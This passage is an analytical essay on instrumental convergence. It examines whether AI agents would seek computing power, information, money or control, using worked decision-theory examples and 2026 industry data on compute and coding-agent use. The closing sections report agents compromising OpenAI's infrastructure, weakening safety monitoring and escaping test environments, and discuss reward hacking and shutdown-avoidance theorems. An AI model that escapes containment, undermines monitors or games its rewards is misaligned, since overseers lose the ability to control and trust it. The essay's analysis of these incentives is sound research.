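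To find out what agents would pursue, he draws Sia's desires at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, Sia is slightly more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome may be very good or very bad by Sia's standards. An act that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes is usually close to average, so it is less likely to be the best.

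He finds two other biases in decisions with several stages. Sia will often tend to keep its present desires, and it will favour choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has a 90% chance of passing up the first.

Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia, his hypothetical agent, can't know what it will choose afterwards. But he considers one-off decisions, and the main reason to want a faster processor or a better sensor is to improve later decisions. His result about keeping choices open is more relevant, though it isn't a bias towards safety, since in one of his examples the act that opens up the most later choices is playing Russian roulette.

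His results differ from Tarsney's partly because he lets an agent care about how it reaches an outcome. If Sia sees a proof found on stolen computers as a different result from the same proof found honestly, stealing the computers no longer makes available every result that honesty does, plus others. The argument from larger sets of options then doesn't apply. That argument applies better to agents that care only about the final result.

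Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help a wide range of agents reach their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

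Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he works for a salary. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Arguments that AI will disempower humanity depend on the third claim, and he thinks the leading ones don't establish it.

One of those arguments is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent that is shut down stays in one state, while an agent that keeps running can reach many. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states therefore favour staying on. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. Most ways of shuffling the rewards then favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. If a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland as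 much like being switched off, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. The theorem also doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce.

These objections are strong against using counting to predict a catastrophe, but much weaker against the claim that an agent will buy something useful at a fair price, which depends only on the first two claims. To predict what it will buy, we need to know what limits its decisions.

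### A prover, a drug designer and a trader

Suppose three agents each have some money to spend on their goals. One proves theorems, one designs drugs, and one trades against rivals.

The prover's axioms already settle every statement it can prove, so it has only a computation gap. It would seek processors, memory, electricity and better algorithms. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine consuming the Earth to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The prover has no use for a microscope, but a journal subscription may be very useful because it can build on published theorems without proving them again.

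The drug designer has one patient trial left, which costs 20 and pays 100 if the drug works. Its best candidate has a 30% chance, so the trial is worth 30 − 20 = 10. Longer simulation would find a candidate with a 33% chance, which adds 3. The agent could instead test the present candidate in a laboratory, with a test that is right 80% of the time whether or not the drug works. It would then run the trial only after a good result. That happens 38% of the time, and the drug works in 24 of those 38 cases, so the expected payoff is

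0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 20 = 16.4.

The laboratory test therefore adds 6.4. If the test and the simulation each cost 1, the agent should buy the test first. The simulation then still adds about 2, so the agent should buy it too. An agent with better simulations and a less reliable laboratory might buy the simulation first.

How much the trader gains from more computing power depends on how much its rivals have. Suppose two traders are racing to find a mispriced contract worth 100, and each one's chance of finding it first equals its share of their combined computing power. If a unit of computing costs 1, each will buy 25 units, because beyond that an extra unit adds less than 1 to its expected winnings. If the price halves, each will buy 50. Each still spends 25 and wins half the time, so the extra computing gains them nothing. Yet neither can safely stay at 25 units, because it would win only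 a third of the time if its rival bought 50.

The trader would also pay for facts that its rivals lack, since the price already reflects most of what everyone knows. It might also spend money to keep those facts from its rivals or to hide its own plans from them. The prover gains nothing from a rival's ignorance, unless it cares about finding the proof first.

### Is computing power more general than a sensor?

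All three agents want processors, but only the drug designer wants a microscope. Computing power looks like the better candidate for a convergent instrumental goal, because the same machines can search for proofs or simulate molecules.

That comparison is unfair because it compares a whole category with a single item. A chip built only to mine bitcoin is also computing hardware, and it serves about as few goals as a microscope. Observation in general is useful to any agent whose payoff depends on facts it doesn't yet know, which probably includes most agents that act outside mathematics. Access to a well-equipped laboratory is useful for many of these agents' goals, though not for proving theorems.

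Money can be an even more general resource than computing. Suppose an agent has 4 to spend and will soon receive one of ten equally likely tasks. Each task needs a different instrument, which costs 4 and adds 20 to the payoff. Extra computing also costs 4 and adds 5 to the payoff of any task. An instrument bought now has a 1 in 10 chance of being the right one, so its expected value is 2, which is less than its price. The best plan is to keep the money until the task arrives and then buy the right instrument. If nobody will sell the instrument at short notice, the agent should buy the computing, which is worth slightly more than it costs.

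An agent that doesn't know which limit it will meet next therefore has reason to want money, or something it can easily exchange. The prover might then study markets and the kind of data the trader uses, just to earn money for more processors. This indirect route makes the thesis more plausible but specific predictions harder, because almost any purchase could be a means to another.

Information and processors also differ in how easily agents can share them. Any number of agents can use a published measurement, but a processor busy with one agent's work can't do another's. An agent that needs more processors is therefore more likely to compete with people than one that needs published data. A private fact in a market is more like a processor, because it loses value as others learn it.

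### Small gains at smaller prices

In a chaotic system, large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only slightly, and many other resources also bring smaller gains as an agent acquires more of them. These diminishing returns limit how much the agent benefits, but the amount it acquires also depends on what it must give up to get more. An agent should keep acquiring a resource until the next unit is worth less than what it would give up for it.

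The table shows how much three agents would buy at two prices. The first gains the same amount each time its stock of the resource grows tenfold, the second can never gain more than 10, and the third needs three units and has no use for a fourth.

| Value of x units | Bought at a price of 1 | Bought at a price of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × log₁₀ x | 4.3 | 434 |
| 10 − 10/x | 3.2 | 32 |
| 10 if x is at least 3, otherwise 0 | 3 | 3 |

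When the price falls by a factor of 100, the first agent buys 100 times as much, but the value of its stock rises only from 6.4 to 26.4. Although its returns diminish steeply, people competing for the same resource would still face a hundredfold increase in the agent's demand.

Bostrom makes this argument about resources in space. Once an agent could build probes that copy themselves, it could keep gathering material with very little extra effort. It might continue indefinitely even if it cared only about its home planet, using the material to calculate better plans and build stronger defences.

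His most extreme example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there were 32. Suppose it values success at 1, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. The first check is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If each check uses resources that the agent values at 0.0001, it checks once and stops. If checks use nothing it values and it has nothing else to do, it never has a reason to stop.

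An agent that uses resources to check its work gives up whatever else it could have done with them. A processor can't do other work while it counts paperclips for the fifth time, so an agent with a second goal would stop counting sooner. An agent that was content with 99.9% certainty wouldn't check the count at all.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied which resources an agent would seek, using a model of a universe divided into regions where the agent can spend resources in one region and collect them in another. A "cheap lunch" in their model is a plan that ties up resources for a while, then returns them with extra, such as building solar panels. If the agent is indifferent to a region, taking a cheap lunch there never leaves it worse off, provided that its other plans don't need the same resources at the time. The extra resources have positive value only if its best plan includes an action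 that needs them. In the model, the agent trades with others only while trading gains it more than taking what they have.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that extra resources never do harm. Gallow points out that a longer list of options takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than others can cause resentment. Competition can also make resources harder to acquire. Bostrom accepts that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or faces rivals of similar power.

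### Controlling what can't be predicted

When neither more data nor more computing would improve a forecast much, an agent may do better by changing the thing it can't predict. Suppose a grower's crop is worth 100 and there is a 30% chance that frost will destroy it tonight. Covering the plants costs 20 and protects them completely. Without a forecast, the grower should cover them, because that guarantees 80, while leaving them uncovered gives 70 on average.

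A perfect forecast would raise the expected payoff to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so it is worth 14. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the grower would cover the plants whatever it predicted. Even after it predicts no frost, the chance of frost is 22%, and covering is worthwhile above 20%. A heater that keeps the air above freezing would raise the payoff to 100. It is worth 20 to a grower with the poor forecast but only 6 to one with the perfect forecast, so control is worth more to an agent that can't predict.

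The trader has a similar choice if it can't predict a price but is large enough to move it. In a chaotic system, an agent that can keep correcting small errors may not need a long forecast.

Researchers can study these incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how an agent's decisions and chance events affect each other and the agent's payoff. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes observation incentives from intervention incentives. An agent has an observation incentive for a fact if learning it has a positive value of information, and an intervention incentive if setting it would have a positive value of control. The grower has both incentives for frost, since it would help to know whether frost is coming and to be able to prevent it.

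An agent may benefit from controlling something it cannot influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore defined an instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the agent can affect its payoff through that thing. A grower who can only cover the plants has no such incentive for the temperature, because covers don't change it. With a heater, a path of arrows leads from the grower's decision through the temperature to the payoff. Everitt and colleagues proved that the pattern of arrows is enough to determine where such an incentive can arise. The size of the incentive depends on the numbers, so the agent's behaviour still depends on costs.

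Some agents might want information for its own sake. Laurent Orseau and other computer scientists have studied formal models called knowledge-seeking agents, whose final goal is to learn about their environment. Such an agent would accept the seismic reading that was right 52% of the time, which the oil company had no use for. Its designer would have to define learning carefully. An agent rewarded for every observation it couldn't predict might watch coin tosses forever, while one rewarded only for reducing its uncertainty about how the world works would get no reward from watching tosses of a coin it already knew was fair.

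A knowledge-seeking agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to buy processors, because calculation can't add information to its evidence. It would want sensors and experiments. An experiment requires the agent to set one condition and hold others steady, so even an agent that valued only knowledge could have a reason to seek control over what it was studying.

Trying to control people may increase an agent's uncertainty, because they can resist in ways it didn't foresee. Gallow makes this point about eliminating humans. A future without them might be easier to predict, but a plan to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they responded, and so leave more to chance than the alternatives.

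## Checking the prediction against what is acquired

In the worked examples, the prover bought processors and the drug designer bought a laboratory test. Real purchases are harder to interpret, because few buyers know how large their computation and information gaps are. But we can check a prediction of the theory. If thinking becomes much cheaper, people whose work depends on experiments should soon find they can't run enough of them.

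### Hypotheses waiting for a test

AI has sped up some kinds of thinking for scientists. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

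The result fits the prediction, but a backlog can grow even when testing gets faster. Suppose a laboratory came up with 10 hypotheses a month and tested 8 before it used AI, and now comes up with 14 and tests 9. Its backlog used to grow by 2 a month and now grows by 5.

A longer backlog also doesn't by itself make each test more valuable. If the laboratory tests its best ideas first and AI adds only unlikely ones, the next hypothesis may have a 5% chance of being right, as it did before. If AI adds good ideas and that chance rises to 15%, another test is worth about three times as much. The survey counted people whose backlogs had grown, which doesn't distinguish these cases. The answers are also impressions, and few scientists count their untested hypotheses.

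The scientists whose backlogs shrank may have used AI to run tests faster. Or they may have used it to discard weak hypotheses without testing them, in which case computation would be replacing experiments.

Spending on automated laboratories, where robots run the experiments, would be stronger evidence than opinions because the buyers risk their own money. But a laboratory that buys a robot to replace two technicians and runs the same number of experiments has only saved on wages. The purchase shows that experiments were the limit only if the laboratory then runs more of them and gets more useful results.

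### Chips as laboratory equipment

AI companies spend heavily on computing power. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI research uses chips to run experiments as well as to think, so this spending doesn't necessarily mean that these companies lack thought.

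A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually can't tell by reasoning whether it will work. The normal test is to train one small model with the new method and another without it, then compare them. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need the test, because the code, the data and the random numbers determine the result. Strictly speaking, then, the researcher is limited by computation. In practice, the researcher learns the result by experiment, like an engineer testing a model wing in a wind tunnel. Having more chips lets researchers run more of these tests, but it doesn't give them better ideas to try.

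The total bill for new chips is the same whatever a company uses them for. A company short of thought could use them to run more AI agents, and one short of experiments could use them for more training runs. A company short of neither might still need them to serve its customers.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives some idea of how little we can learn about any one model from a company's total spending. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, relays Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

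If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter.

Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, this is because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for what works. Better algorithms therefore depend partly on computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments to find them. A company that needs less computing power for each model can still want as much as it can get.

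### Paying for more thought

A better sign of demand for thought is how much researchers use AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

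OpenAI's real costs are probably below its list prices, and some of the increase came from switching to more expensive models. Even so, researchers found uses for much more machine labour. Much of it was ordinary work, such as writing code and watching training runs. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of this improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers handed over, rather than from better agents.

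These rates don't show what the agents lacked when they failed. OpenAI's September report has a more useful clue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A person who steps in may supply a fact, such as which dataset to use, or point out a mistake that the agent could have found itself. Sorting the interventions into these two kinds would be an easy way to find out whether the agents needed information or better reasoning.

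OpenAI expects the limits to change as agents improve. The September report calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The agents could be the cause, but OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown.

### Did agents or chips speed up the research?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is seriously limited because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

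Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration, and argues that the true share is below 50%. The argument starts from a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose agents make research labour four times as productive. With the same number of chips, the company's progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Each extra chip also adds about 2.1 times as much progress as before, because researchers have more ideas ready to test. The company therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips. If it also quadruples its chips, progress is four times as fast.

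Tadepalli argues that some of the credit for such an acceleration belongs to the extra chips. The agents get credit for the factor of 2.1 if we ask what they would have achieved with the old chips. If we ask instead what would have happened had the agents never existed, their credit also includes the gains from any chips the company bought because of them. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

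The formula also shows why a research budget can be a poor guide to what is scarce. A company that follows it and spends optimally always puts 55% of its budget into labour and 45% into computing, whatever they cost. If the price of labour falls to a tenth, the company buys ten times as much labour and the split stays the same. With other formulas, the split changes with prices.

A survey question in OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring the value of each input. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the coding agents. If those were the most they would give up, they valued the two losses equally. In Greenblatt's formula, however, losing 30% of the computing power slows progress to 85% of its former speed, while losing 40% of the labour slows it to 76%. On that assumption, the researchers thought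 computing more important than the formula implies. Exponents of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing would fit their answers.

That calculation rests on a hypothetical question, and people may have reasons unrelated to research for not wanting to lose colleagues. But it suggests that OpenAI's researchers were short of computing even after agents had given them much more labour. It doesn't show whether they wanted the computing for experiments or for something else.

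Figures on how AI companies divide their computing power would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish them. The figures would be most useful if they separated chips running research agents, chips running experiments, and chips serving customers.

### When OpenAI restricted its best models

An event at OpenAI tested whether computing power is as flexible as the theory assumes. On 7 August, the company required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

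These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other work for most of the freed chips within a week, which supports the claim that computing power serves many ends. A laboratory that had to stop using its microscope for one project might not find another use for it so quickly.

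It is weaker evidence about how much that computing was worth. OpenAI already had the chips, so researchers had reason to use them for any work that had some value. They might not have paid the full price of new chips to do the same work.

### How AI agents spend a budget

Human managers decide what companies buy, so those purchases are only indirect evidence about what an AI would seek. An AI agent's own choices are more direct evidence. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, where each test had a price, GPT-5 working alone spent more per case and was right less often than when MAI-DxO organised its reasoning. On its own, it had ordered too many tests, or the wrong ones, when more careful thought would have helped.

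GPT-5 therefore didn't divide its effort well, at least on those cases. That doesn't mean it valued observation for its own sake, because an agent that isn't rewarded for saving money has no reason to avoid an expensive test. It does still have reason to choose the tests that lead to the right diagnosis.

Language models can also think for too long, as several did on Zhao and colleagues' questions about rare facts. But the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so the results are stronger evidence that the extra thinking was useless or harmful than of how long the models would have chosen to think.

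A cleaner experiment could use the drilling decision, with an agent deciding whether to buy a seismic reading before choosing whether to drill. The experimenter would vary the reading's accuracy and price. Readings that are right 80%, 60% and 52% of the time are worth 17, 4 and nothing, respectively. At a price of 5, a sensible agent would buy only the 80% reading. An agent that bought all three would probably be following a habit of checking.

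The experimenter could test whether the agent stops at a sensible point by offering it up to two readings, each 80% accurate and with independent errors. After a positive first reading, the second is worth about 2.1, because the company would not drill if it were negative. After a negative first reading, the second is worth nothing, because the company would not drill whatever the result. At a price of 1, the agent should therefore buy a second reading only if the first is positive. At a price of 5, it should always stop after one.

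The same numbers could test whether an agent prefers gathering new information or thinking. In half the trials, the agent could buy a new reading, and in the other half it could pay to process recordings it already owned, with identical costs and benefits. If it believed the stated accuracy but regularly paid for one and refused the other, it would be showing a preference that the payoffs don't explain.

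Experiments like these matter because current agents learn many of their habits in training. If training rewarded a model for searching the web before it answered, the model may search even when the answer is in front of it. Such a search looks like information-seeking even if the model has not worked out that it would help. Varying the price and usefulness of a search would help distinguish habit from information-seeking, because a habit should respond less to these changes.

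More alarming behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that the company later described two internal coding agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments. An agent that escapes may gain access to more computers and more information, so the escape alone doesn't show which it was seeking, if either.

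Flawed training is another possible cause. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a mistake in how a training task awards its rewards can lead a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways, and that some recent incidents are linked to such faulty tasks. An agent with that habit might break out of a test simply because breaking rules had raised its score before. Investigators could learn more from what an agent did after it got out. Starting more copies of itself would suggest that it escaped to get computing power, and searching for the test's answers would suggest that it escaped to get information. Going straight back to its assigned task would suggest that the barrier had merely blocked its work.
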